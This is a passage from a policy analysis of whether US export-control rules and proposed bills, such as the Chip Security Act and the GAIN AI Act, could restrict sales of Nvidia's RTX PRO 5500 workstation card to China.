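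This seems unlikely, because the same generation includes cheap gaming cards that nobody in Congress has described as a threat. Lawmakers are more likely to define the class by performance, as the existing rules do. The RTX PRO 5500 has about 8 percent of the B300's TPP, so a limit near the B300's level would not affect the card. A limit close to the current thresholds could restrict it, because Nvidia designed the card to comply with them by only a small margin.

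The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and would require sellers to report signs of diversion. Nvidia has argued against mandatory kill switches and back doors in chips because hackers could exploit them. Location checks are a milder requirement, and Fleet Intelligence suggests that they are technically possible. But making them mandatory would remove the customer's right to refuse, which Huang told senators some customers and countries would want to keep.

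As introduced, the Chip Security Act covers products in the same control-list entries as the November rule, so it would not apply to the RTX PRO 5500. Location checks would also serve little purpose for a card that Chinese companies can legally buy. If Congress extended the checks to such cards, Beijing might object. China's internet regulator has already cited data security as a reason to stop purchases of Nvidia chips, and it would have a stronger reason if the cards reported their location to an American company.

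A new version of the GAIN AI Act could affect the card more than either of these bills, if Congress wrote it broadly enough to include workstation products. A rule that put American buyers first would leave Chinese customers only what remained of an already short supply, and any American order could lengthen their wait.

However, critics who want to stop sales of the card do not need a new law. BIS could narrow the exemption for workstation products by regulation, and in November it showed it was willing to put a major rule into force without first seeking comments. As of 5 December, it had announced no such plan for the RTX PRO 5500.
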